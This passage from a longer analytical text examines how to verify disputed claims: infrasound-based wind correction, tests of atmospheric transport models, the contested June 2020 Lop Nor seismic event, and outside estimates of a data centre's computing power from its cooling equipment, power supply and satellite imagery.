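If the source is known exactly, researchers can also turn the calculation round and use the sound to correct the wind. *Assimilation of atmospheric infrasound data to constrain tropospheric and stratospheric winds* did this with 370 of the Hukkakero explosions from 2001 to 2018. The method, a Kalman filter, moves the wind in the weather data part of the way towards the wind that the sound implies:

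new wind = old wind + K × (measured wind − old wind)

K = s² / (s² + m²)

Here s is the uncertainty of the old wind estimate and m is the uncertainty of the measurement. If the weather data give a crosswind of 10 metres per second, the sound implies 12 and both uncertainties are 1, then K is 0.5 and the corrected wind is 11. If the uncertainty of the weather data is understated as 0.25, K falls to 0.06 and the corrected wind is only 10.1.

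The researchers expected this problem because their weather ensemble had only ten versions, and a small ensemble often understates the uncertainty. They therefore repeated the calculation with s doubled. They would normally have chosen the multiplier that brought the corrected winds closest to independent measurements, but they had no reliable measurements, so they could only report how much the choice changed the results. Without the doubling, most corrections were smaller than 0.2 metres per second.

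The result also depends on m. They assumed that the array measures direction with a standard deviation of 0.05°, or about 0.24 metres per second of crosswind. For the same array, Blixt and colleagues had estimated 1.0 to 1.5°, or 5 to 7 metres per second. That estimate is probably too large, because it is the width of a peak, and the peak's centre can be located more precisely than that. But if the true error is anywhere near that large, the explosion data should have changed the wind estimates much less than they did.

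The correction reduced the uncertainty of the wind for every explosion, but this does not show that the correction worked. The new variance, (1 − K) × s², does not depend on the measured wind, so it shrinks even if the measurement is wrong. The corrected winds also reproduce the directions of the same explosions better, because the filter moved them towards those directions. Using the 370 explosions to validate the corrected atmosphere would therefore count the same evidence twice.

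An independent test needs different data, such as another station's record of the same explosion or measurements from a balloon that reached the right height. Above 36 kilometres, more than three-quarters of the corrections had the same sign, which suggests that the weather data had a systematic error. To test whether the error persists, researchers could estimate it from the explosions of 2001 to 2012, correct for it in the later years and see whether the predicted directions improve.

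The same rule applies to more elaborate methods. In *Atmospheric wind and temperature profiles inversion using infrasound*, Vera Rodriguez, Näsholm and Le Pichon adjust an atmospheric model, within physical limits, until it agrees with a set of infrasound observations. A model that can be adjusted more flexibly can match the observations more easily, so a good match is weaker evidence unless it is with observations kept out of the adjustment.

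### Tracers and isotope plants

To test models of airborne material, researchers release a gas that is harmless, easy to measure and almost absent from ordinary air. In the European Tracer Experiment they released 340 kilograms of a fluorocarbon from Brittany over about 12 hours, starting on 23 October 1994. A network of 168 ground stations in 17 countries collected air samples for the next few days, while modelling groups predicted the cloud's path in real time.

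Many of the models followed the broad movement of this cloud across Europe. Researchers released a second tracer in November, in different weather, and the models did much worse. They generally predicted far more tracer at ground level than the stations measured. The first release alone would have made the models look more accurate than they were.

Radioxenon from medical isotope plants provides a test closer to nuclear monitoring. In 2015, participants from seven countries used chimney measurements from a plant in Belgium to predict xenon-133 levels at an IMS station in south-western Germany. Some predicted the highest readings well, but none did so for the low readings, perhaps because smaller nuclear facilities had contributed to them. This is a serious limitation for monitoring, since xenon from a hidden test may also add only a little to the background.

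A larger exercise followed in 2016, using a month of releases from a plant in Sydney and six stations between 680 and about 17,000 kilometres away. The organisers withheld the amounts released so that participants could not tune their models to give the right result. Participants calculated what a release of one unit in each time interval would add at each station, and the organisers then multiplied these values by the real emissions. No combination of model and weather data was best at every station, and accuracy did not depend on distance.

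More detailed weather data made no significant difference in that exercise. But a finer grid had greatly improved the predicted deposits in Sweden from the 2017 ruthenium cloud. One likely reason is that xenon doesn't dissolve much in rain, whereas rain washes particles out of the air, often in small areas that a coarse grid misses. A model can therefore pass a test with xenon or a tracer gas and still make large errors with particles of barium or ruthenium.

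Volcanic ash can test how well a model predicts the transport of particles. CTBTO reports that predictions of the ash plume from Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull eruption in 2010 agreed well with observations. But nobody directly measured how much ash the volcano released, so the comparison tests the plume's predicted path better than its predicted concentration.

### When a good test result does not carry over

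A model may be accurate under test conditions but wrong about the disputed event. The yield formula developed for Nevada failed on an Alaskan island. The Joint Verification Experiment was useful because it provided a measured yield at the Soviet site.

The season matters as much as the site when testing a model of sound propagation. A formula fitted to the records Silber and colleagues made in New Mexico in October 2024 would have worked well on another calm day. But in May, with the same charge and almost the same sensors, it would have predicted periods that were too short at the upwind stations.

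The Finnish series has a similar gap. All its explosions were between 10 August and 20 September, when stratospheric winds at the site are typically below 10 metres per second. In January they average more than 40 at that latitude and can exceed 100. Thirty years of late-summer data are therefore little help in estimating errors in midwinter, when a small percentage error in the wind would shift the sound much farther.

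Known sources also tend to be easier to detect than disputed ones. The Sayarim team stacked its explosives in a rough hemisphere and detonated them upwards to send as much energy as possible into the air, and announced the time so that others could set up extra arrays. A state hiding a test would try to limit the energy reaching the air and keep the time secret. The detection of a 77-tonne explosion at 6,300 kilometres therefore shows what the network can do in good conditions, and an analyst should not use it to estimate the chance of detecting a concealed explosion of the same size.

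Agreement between models can mislead too, because many of them use the same weather data. Suppose five transport models each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, plus a shared error from the weather data with a standard deviation of 2. Their predictions will differ from one another by only about 1 unit, and someone who assumed independence would give their average an uncertainty of 1/√5, or 0.45. The true figure is

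√(2² + 1²/5) = 2.05

which is more than four times as large. Adding more models of the same kind cannot reduce it below 2. Running each model with weather data from several forecasting centres shows part of the shared error, but those centres also use many of the same balloon and satellite measurements. Known releases reveal the whole error, provided that they cover enough different kinds of weather. Outside estimates of data-centre power raise the same problem, with far fewer known cases to test them on.

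## The disputed Lop Nor event of 22 June 2020

China carried out its nuclear tests at Lop Nor, in the desert of Xinjiang, western China, until 1996. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device in June 2020. The public evidence consists mainly of faint signals at one seismic station about 800 kilometres away.

### What each side said

The accusation included few details that could be checked against sensor data. Its official text is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, had used decoupling to hide them, and had carried out "one such yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. He gave no time, place, magnitude or yield for that test. He mentioned yields "in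 the hundreds of tons" only for tests that he said China was preparing.

Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave new details at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He said that the event occurred at 09:18 UTC with a magnitude of 2.75, and that a station in Kazakhstan recorded it from about 450 miles (720 kilometres) away. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Yeaw would not give a yield or say whether the United States had other intelligence. In Geneva on 23 February he spoke more cautiously of "a probable explosion", according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

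China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests. Its officials offered no other explanation for the signals, and *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, treats that as a reason to take the accusation seriously. The lack of an explanation is weak evidence, because a government that routinely withholds its seismic data would probably say equally little about a small earthquake.

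The CTBTO made two statements that seem to conflict. On 6 February it said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this. On 17 February it said that the network had detected two very small events at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the reason for the change unclear, but suggests that the CTBTO and the United States may have been in contact, because the later statement came out on the day Yeaw spoke.

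A simpler explanation is that the CTBTO was answering different questions. On 6 February it had only a date, and it was responding to reports of a test of several hundred tonnes. Its reviewed bulletin listed one event in the region that day, a magnitude 3.9 earthquake 80 minutes after 09:18 and at least 200 kilometres from the test site. The bulletin requires signals from three stations, so it would leave out events that only one station recorded well. Once the United States had published the event's time to the minute, analysts could search that part of each station's record for fainter signals.

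The CTBTO also changed its wording, from saying on 6 February that its network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more to saying on 17 February that it could identify them. "Identify" is more accurate, because the network had detected something much smaller. China's ambassador in Vienna had cited the first statement as full proof that the accusation was groundless, but the statement did not prove this.

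### Where the two events happened

The CTBTO placed the events near 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E. The latitudes differ by 0.43°, or 47.8 kilometres, and the longitudes by 0.41°, or 34.5 kilometres this far north. The distance between the two locations is therefore

√(47.8² + 34.5²) ≈ 59 kilometres

Neither location is at the test site. China fired most of its last underground tests near 41.6°N, 88.7°E, about 114 kilometres from the southern location and 97 from the northern one. The site is large, so the distances depend on the reference point. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts both events more than 100 kilometres away.

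Two jolts a few seconds apart can come from an underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, but both would have to happen in the same place. If the published locations are accurate to within 20 kilometres, the two events were not an explosion and the collapse of its cavity, and neither took place in the known test area.

The CTBTO gave no uncertainty for the locations, but it is probably large. The Norwegian observatory NORSAR found the signal independently and warned that it could not fix the location closely, as Liang reports, because only one good station had recorded it. That station is Makanchi, an IMS array in eastern Kazakhstan at about 46.8°N, 82.3°E. The coordinates correspond to these directions and distances from the array:

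| Place | Direction from Makanchi | Distance from Makanchi |
|---|---|---|
| Southern location | 138° | 880 km |
| Northern location | 135° | 865 km |
| Test area (41.6°N, 88.7°E) | 136° | 770 km |

The two published locations lie less than 4° apart as seen from Makanchi, with the test area between them. An array's estimate of a faint wave's direction can easily be off by 2°, which is about 30 kilometres at this distance. Two such errors in opposite directions would make a single source look like two sources 59 kilometres apart, so both events may well have happened in the same place.

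Placing the two events in the test area requires assuming a larger error. The published locations are 95 and 110 kilometres farther from Makanchi than the test area is. At the usual 8 kilometres for each second of lag between P and S waves, analysts would have had to overestimate the lag by 12 to 14 seconds for both events. They could have misjudged the start of a weak S wave, particularly with waves from two events overlapping, but nobody has published evidence of such an error.

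EMSC, a European earthquake centre, used 17 stations to locate another earthquake that day, of magnitude 3.9, and the 95% error ellipse still extended up to 22 kilometres from the estimated epicentre. With one station and much weaker waves, an error of 30 kilometres would be unsurprising and an error of 100 kilometres would be possible.

The 12-second gap also suggests a shared source. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes an automatic search of the wider region that found about ten small events a day. At that rate, the chance of an unrelated event following a given one within 12 seconds is about one in 700, and even with ten times as many events it would be only one in 70. The pair could therefore be an explosion and a collapse, a small earthquake and its aftershock, or two blasts at the same mine.

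SWP favours the collapse explanation and says the Kazakh station recorded a collapse. However, a collapse fits poorly with the American claim that China muffled the explosion. A well-muffled explosion puts little pressure on the cavity walls, so it should normally leave the cavity standing. If the cavity failed within 12 seconds, it was probably too small or too weak for the device, and the muffling was probably poor.

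### How large an explosion it would have been

Yeaw gave a magnitude without naming the scale, and it is not clear which of the two events he meant. SWP uses the term "Richter scale", which is properly a local magnitude for nearby earthquakes, but the yield formulas need a body-wave magnitude (mb). The two scales can differ by several tenths for a small event, and a difference of 0.3 would change the calculated yield by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

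Suppose that 2.75 is an mb. With the Semipalatinsk constants, which the National Research Council also uses for Lop Nor, the yield is

Y = 10^[(2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75] = 0.0054 kilotons

or about 5 tonnes. The Nevada constant, for ground that carries waves poorly, gives 18 tonnes. With the slope of 1 that the Council prefers for very small explosions, these become 20 and 50 tonnes.

| Who estimated it | Explosion in contact with the rock | Explosion muffled in a cavity |
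|---|---|---|
| Formulas above | 5–50 tonnes | 100–2,000 tonnes |
| NORSAR, as reported by Osugi | 3–15 tonnes | No figure |
| Ben Dando of NORSAR, to Brumfiel | Perhaps tens of tonnes | Hundreds of tonnes, or even a kiloton |
| SWP | 10 tonnes | At least 200–400 tonnes |

The estimates for an unmuffled explosion agree well given how little data there is, and all are far below the CTBTO's limit of 500 tonnes. An explosion of that size in direct contact with the rock at Lop Nor would have an mb of about 4.2, so its waves would be about thirty times larger than those of the event Yeaw described.

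The figures for a muffled explosion also depend on the assumed decoupling factor. SWP multiplies its 10 tonnes by 20 to 40, the usual factors for hard rock. That seems reasonable, since China tested in granite and similar rock at Lop Nor, according to Liang. The record factor in salt is about 70, but decoupling in salt requires a thick layer hundreds of metres down. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but a dry lake's salt crust is not enough. The last column of the first row applies SWP's factors to the whole range of 5 to 50 tonnes, which shows that "200 to 400" is more precise than the evidence allows.

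An explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes would also need a large chamber. Scaling down from the National Research Council's figure for 1 kiloton in salt gives a radius of about 15 to 18 metres at a depth of a kilometre. Engineers could dig a chamber that size, but they would have to remove about 13,000 to 26,000 cubic metres of rock, and satellite images might show the spoil.

SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is that large only if the explosion took place in a cavity, and the only public reason to assume a cavity is the American claim that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without a cavity, 5 to 50 tonnes of ordinary explosive would produce the same waves.

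### Explosion, earthquake or industrial blast

The best evidence for an explosion is the ratio of P to S waves. Dando, who heads seismology and verification at NORSAR, told Brumfiel that the ratios fit an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and he thought a natural event was still possible. NORSAR explained in a release, quoted by Liang, that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly at a single station. Makanchi may lie in a direction where the S waves were weak.

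Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes Yeaw as saying that the data were "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". He based this judgement on a comparison with past explosions and earthquakes, but the United States has not published the comparison. How well it supports his judgement depends on how many earthquakes the analysts compared, how many of those were as small as this event and as close to Lop Nor, and how often one of them looked like an explosion in the Makanchi station's recordings.

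The strength of the seismic evidence also depends on how the United States found the event. If Kitov's ten events a day were spread evenly over his search region, about 280 a year would fall within 120 kilometres of the test area. If one ordinary event in 20 looked like an explosion at a single station (an invented figure), there would be about 14 such false alarms a year. Most of Kitov's events cluster elsewhere in the region, so the real number is probably smaller. An analyst who searched several years of records for a suspicious event would still probably find one. If an intercepted message had already pointed to the afternoon of 22 June, the same signal would be much stronger evidence. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that the claim may well be based on secret intelligence.

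Christopher Wright, whose analysis of the 2010 North Korean case had supported a nuclear test there, was more sceptical about the 2020 event. He told Science (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026) that a few to several tonnes of chemical explosive could have caused the shaking. In his view, nothing published about the signal shows that it came from an explosion, that any explosion was nuclear, or that it happened at the test site.

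The time of day fits an industrial blast. The event occurred at 09:18 UTC on a Monday, which was mid-afternoon at Lop Nor. Of Kitov's 30 events, 20 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, where an even spread would put about 11. He takes this as a sign that mines and other industry caused most of them. Yeaw replied that the signals pointed to a single charge. This makes an ordinary mine blast less likely, because those use a sequence of small charges, but a mine, a construction crew or the army could still have fired a single chemical charge of some 10 tonnes.

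### Searches of the images and the seismic records

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nor from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change and called the result inconclusive. A small test deep in an existing tunnel might leave nothing visible, and China could have used another part of the site. The images would have looked much the same with or without a test, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

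Other images show activity at the site. Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst, told Science that China had most likely dug two recent shafts there for tests that release nuclear energy. This is evidence of what China may be preparing, but weak evidence of what happened on 22 June 2020. SWP also notes similar construction at the American site in Nevada and the Russian one on Novaya Zemlya.

Kitov searched the seismic records by waveform correlation. The CTBTO's bulletin for the area is complete only down to about magnitude 4, so he expected it to have missed many smaller events. He used 76 earlier events as templates to search IMS data for 21 to 23 June 2020, over an area of roughly 750 by 780 kilometres around Lop Nor. The search produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June, while the reviewed bulletin contained only one for all three days.

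Software generated these candidates, and no analyst has confirmed them. Kitov worked from news reports that gave only a date, and he searched three days because he did not know whether the date was in local time or UTC. He therefore did not examine 09:18 in particular, and does not say whether any of the 12 events happened then.

NORSAR and the CTBTO have since found signals in that minute, but neither has published a full analysis. No correlation study of them appears to have come out by early October 2026. Such a study would be useful if a station that recorded China's tests of the 1990s is still running. A match with an old test would place the event within several kilometres of it. The lack of a match would be weaker evidence, because China could have tested in a new part of the site, or in a cavity, which can change the waveform.

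### The earthquake of February 2022

Analysts had better data for a larger event, of mb 4.8, that seismic stations recorded close to the test site on 27 February 2022. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared its waveforms at stations in central Asia with those of earlier earthquakes and Chinese nuclear tests, and found that they looked more like those of the earthquakes.

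The event also produced its best signals in central Asia and Alaska, and weaker ones in China, Europe and Australia. Gibbons and colleagues think the source probably sent out more energy in some directions than in others, which points to an earthquake. They could see the difference only because stations on several continents had recorded the event.

They also located it jointly with past nuclear tests whose positions are well known. If waves from two nearby events travel almost the same path to a station, errors in the model of the ground shift both estimated locations by about the same amount, so the estimated distance between the events is much more accurate than either location.

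None of this was possible with the public data from June 2020. The 2022 event was about two magnitude units larger, so its waves were about a hundred times as large. A station that recorded the 2022 waves at fifty times the noise level would have recorded the 2020 waves at half the noise level.

*A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996. Even the smallest produced waves more than a hundred times larger than those of a magnitude 2.75 event. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) identified the October 1993 test by its weak surface waves at a single array in Norway. But they could not classify an aftershock of an earthquake in the region the same way, because waves from the main shock an hour earlier still hid the aftershock's surface waves.

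### Data that would separate the explanations

The three main explanations predict different readings, and analysts could check several of them with records that already exist.

| Evidence | Nuclear test and cavity collapse | Earthquake and aftershock | Two industrial blasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ground motion in the earlier event | Upwards at every station | Up at some stations, down at others | Upwards at every station |
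| First ground motion in the later event | Downwards at every station | Usually the same pattern as the earlier event | Upwards at every station |
| Waveforms of the two events | Different | Very similar | Similar |
| Depth | Less than about a kilometre | Often several kilometres | At or near the surface |
| What remains today | Fission products and broken rock or a void | Little or nothing | A pit or quarry face |

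The easiest check is to compare the waveforms of the two signals in the Makanchi record that NORSAR already has. A close match, like that between the 1997 Kara Sea earthquake and its aftershock, would count against an explosion followed by a collapse. If the lag between P and S waves is also the same for both, the sources were at the same distance from Makanchi. Noise and the overlap between the two signals may blur the comparison, but publishing it would at least show how much.

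Satellite images of the two published locations would test the third explanation. If they showed a quarry or road cutting at either location, with fresh damage after 22 June, a 10-tonne blast there would be an ordinary event. Rodgers and Bermudez studied the tunnels, which are about a hundred kilometres away from these locations.

Records from more stations would help most. Paul Richards of Columbia University told Science that the China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, largely closed to outsiders, and that Chinese seismologists surely have records of the event. He suggested encouraging China to direct others to those records. Records from several directions could fix the location to within a few kilometres and show whether the weak S waves appeared only at Makanchi. China could support its denial most easily by releasing them. They would be less convincing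 if China chose which ones to release, but outsiders could check their timing and waveforms against the Makanchi record.

The United States could also publish more. Yeaw said he had examined additional data, and SWP mentions that national monitoring stations also recorded the event. If the United States published its comparison of past earthquakes and explosions, others could calculate a likelihood ratio instead of relying on an official's summary.

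Radioactive material would be the only direct evidence of a nuclear explosion. Osugi points out that nobody has announced finding any, although the United States has aircraft that sample the air for it. The xenon isotopes that analysts use to recognise a test decayed long ago, so a new air sample would not help. Longer-lived fission products would still be in the rock, and investigators could look for a cavity by measuring gravity or electrical resistance at the surface. Sampling the rock or surveying the surface would require access to the site, which outsiders do not have while the test ban treaty is not in force.

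An experiment in Nevada may improve the yield estimate. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* reports that on 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons programme, set off an explosion in a tunnel using chemical explosives and tracer materials. The experiment aimed to improve detection of decoupled explosions, the kind that the United States says China carried out in 2020. The results could show how much decoupling muffles an explosion in that rock and how the explosion's P and S waves compare. Applying them to Lop Nor would require correcting for the different ground there, and the measurements that could check that correction are in China.

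## Checking a data centre's claimed size from power, heat and imagery

Outsiders can't see the chips inside a data centre, just as they can't see a nuclear device in a tunnel. But chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the owner has to remove that heat from the building. The equipment that brings the power in and carries the heat out is mostly outdoors, where satellites and aircraft can photograph it.

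### From electricity to heat

A large site usually takes power from the grid through a substation, which lowers the voltage. Some sites also have gas turbines, and most have rows of diesel generators in case the main supply fails. The power runs the chips and the servers, storage and network around them. Water or air carries their heat to chillers, which work like large refrigerators, or to cooling towers, which evaporate water. Fans on this equipment release the heat outdoors.

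| Link | What an outsider can observe | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Substations, power lines, turbines, generators | How much of the equipment is in use, and whether neighbours share it |
| Chips | Sometimes the planned rows of racks, before the roof goes on | Type, number and activity |
| Heat | Temperature of roofs and equipment | How much heat leaves in warm air or water vapour |
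| Cooling | Type of unit, number and width of fans | Fan speed and load |

An analyst has to keep IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, separate from the power of the whole site. The overhead ratio connects them:

overhead ratio = total facility power / IT power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak ratio of total site power to computing power of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless better evidence is available. The average over a year is usually lower, because cooling equipment works hardest on hot days. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025. If a company's claimed 200 megawatts covers the whole site, a ratio of 1.4 leaves only 143 megawatts for computing.

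### From fans to computation

Suppose an analyst counts 100 chillers in a satellite image of an invented site, and chillers of that size can each remove about 1.54 megawatts of heat. The total cooling capacity is 154 megawatts. Some of that removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so the analyst divides by a cooling overhead, here 1.1:

IT power = 154 / 1.1 = 140 megawatts

The next step needs the power per chip. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by about 1.74 to include its share of the servers and other computing equipment. A chip rated at 800 watts therefore accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts:

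number of chips = 140,000 kW / 1.4 kW = 100,000

Each chip in this example can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips rarely reach their top speed in practice, because they wait for data and for one another. If they average 40% of it (their utilisation), then over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

Every step adds uncertainty. Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 140 megawatts, that is a range of 100 to 196 megawatts.

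The type of chip matters more, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 199,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip that serves as a unit of comparison. Epoch AI expects the site to have 395 megawatts and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by late 2028, which would be 2.7 times as much capacity per megawatt. An analyst who knows the power but not the age of the chips, and assumes a capacity per megawatt in the middle of that range, could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.65.

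| Assumption | Factor of uncertainty, either way | Share of the combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| IT power from cooling | 1.4 | 26% |
| Computing speed per megawatt | 1.65 | 58% |
| Utilisation of busy chips (30–52%, an assumed range) | 1.3 | 16% |
| All three together | 1.9 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the squares of the logarithms, assuming the errors are independent. With a combined error factor of 1.9, the estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ operations has a range of roughly 1.6 to 6 × 10²⁶. If purchase records identified the chips, the factor would drop to 1.5. A sharper image of the fans would reduce it much less.

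The utilisation range applies only if the chips are busy. They could be idle or still in boxes, and the chillers would look the same from above, so the calculation gives an upper limit on use but no lower limit. For a cautious upper limit, the analyst takes the high values for power and chip speed and assumes 100% utilisation, which gives about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations. A claim that the site performed 10²⁸ operations in 90 days would be false unless it had cooling that the analyst missed. If the owner claimed 3 × 10²⁶, the image would show only that the site could have done it.

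Electricity meter readings would help show how much of the site's capacity was used. Running the computing equipment alone at 140 megawatts for 90 days takes about 302 gigawatt-hours. A reading of half that for the whole site would mean the chips had spent much of the time idle or switched off.

Units can also mislead. Chip makers often quote speeds for calculations that skip some of the zeros, which doubles the figure, but most training does not use that shortcut. Speed also depends on how many bits each number has. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, and an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these a second. The 10¹⁵ in the example is close to its speed with 16-bit numbers. A count of chips can be ambiguous too. Nvidia's GB200 combines two graphics processors, so "50,000 GB200s" might mean 50,000 processors or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000 processors.

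### Epoch AI's method and its errors

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Counting the fans on a chiller requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

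To estimate a cooling unit's capacity in megawatts from its fans, the researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then fitted formulas that relate cooling capacity to the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area.

The researchers checked one result against a permit for a building at Google's Omaha site. The image showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every 3 gallons a minute, so the permit implies 211.7 megawatts. The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both describe what the towers were built to do, so the comparison does not test how much heat they were removing.

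Epoch AI knew the cooling capacity directly for only two sites, and its estimates were nearly perfect for both. At other sites, its estimates were 77 to 118% of less direct figures, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. This is a weaker test than it seems, because the researchers had tuned the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before tuning. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment.

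Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so their model gave 1.5 gigawatts. They rejected the figure because it was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a less extreme error would have been harder to notice.

Permits and company documents provide a partly independent check. Air-quality permits often list the number and size of a site's backup generators, which the owner may have chosen to match the site's peak demand. But at some of the largest AI sites, the generators cover much less than peak demand. Permits also describe plans, which can change. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building from different sources, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147.

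The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. A range that wide would also fit many other claims. The site's substations allowed a tighter check. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for a planned substation, and a third substation looked about the same size from above, which suggested another 150. The utility later announced that it would supply that amount.

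The same errors apply to the estimates for Colossus 2. January's estimate was 239 megawatts of IT power, and an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range of 171 to 335 megawatts. Even double the estimate would be less than half a gigawatt. This is strong evidence against Musk's gigawatt claim if he meant computing equipment already running. June's estimate of 946 megawatts has a range of 676 to 1,324, which includes a gigawatt.

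Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that satellite images give little information about the number and type of chips or the power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still support broad estimates of capacity. The worked example supports both views, since the cooling equipment narrows the estimate of power fairly well, but the type of chip and how it is used remain the largest unknowns.

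### Checking a construction date

Images are especially useful for checking claims about progress, because a building site changes visibly from month to month. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. A satellite image taken the day before the announcement showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site, consistent with the claim.

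On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from 3 April, in which builders had not finished the foundations. That image was taken 18 days before the announcement, so later images are better evidence. On 10 June, pale material, probably concrete slabs, covered the dark foundation layer, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if it meant the framework, the announcement came about four months early.

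### What a thermal camera measures

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that thermal cameras in space could detect heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but leaves the study of thermal images of working data centres to future research. It mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that takes thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

Resolution matters because the warmest parts of a data centre are small. The 14 cooling fans on the Omaha building have a combined area of about 330 square metres. If they were 10 degrees warmer than their surroundings, they would raise the average temperature of a pixel 100 metres wide by only a third of a degree. With pixels of 3.5 metres, each fan would cover an area of about two pixels.

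A roof is larger but a poor guide to power. Its extra warmth is roughly

temperature rise = heat flow per square metre / rate of heat loss per degree

Suppose an insulated roof leaks 10 watts of heat per square metre. In a light wind, it might lose about 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is above the air temperature, so it would be 1 degree warmer than the air. In a strong wind, it might lose 30 watts per square metre for each degree, so it would be only a third of a degree warmer, even though the chips inside were using just as much power. A roof of 100,000 square metres would leak 1 megawatt, less than 1% of the 154 megawatts of heat that the invented site can remove.

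Sunshine can hide this small effect. Even a white roof may absorb 200 watts per square metre at midday, twenty times the leak in the example. Analysts therefore prefer images from well after sunset. Thick cloud blocks the view day or night. Warm factories or power equipment next door can also add heat unrelated to the chips.

On a cold day the owner can cool the same chips with fewer chillers, so fewer units look warm. Much of a cooling tower's heat leaves in water vapour, so the tower can remove many megawatts while its surface stays only slightly warmer than the air.

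For these reasons, thermal images are better for telling whether a machine is running than for estimating how much power it uses. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a data centre has started operating. A gas turbine is easier to check than a chiller because its exhaust reaches several hundred degrees and the weather makes little difference.

### The Memphis gas turbines

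xAI started running its first Colossus site before the local grid could supply all the power it needed, and brought in gas turbines. According to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025), it installed 35 temporary turbines without air permits. In January 2025 it applied for permits, but only for 15 turbines that it described as permanent.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, hired an aeroplane to photograph the site. Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* explains that the photographer used a handheld thermal camera. In April, the group released the images, which showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat. The mayor of Memphis had claimed that only 15 were in active use, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about the AI industry.

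The images are strong evidence that more than 15 turbines were in use around the time of the flight. If the mayor's number was right for that day, the other 18 hot turbines must have been idling or have stopped too recently to cool down. One flight can't rule this out, and DeSmog wrote only that the heat suggested the turbines were operating. A second flight on another day would have made this explanation much less plausible. The comparison also assumes that the mayor was describing the same period.

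xAI's defence did not depend on the count. A consultant for the company said that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit, as Willison reports. In May 2025 Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced that the site now had 150 megawatts of grid power. xAI was removing the temporary turbines that had powered the first phase, and "about half of the operating turbines" would stay until a second substation was ready. The announcement did not say how many were operating, so nobody could check that promise by counting turbines in an image.

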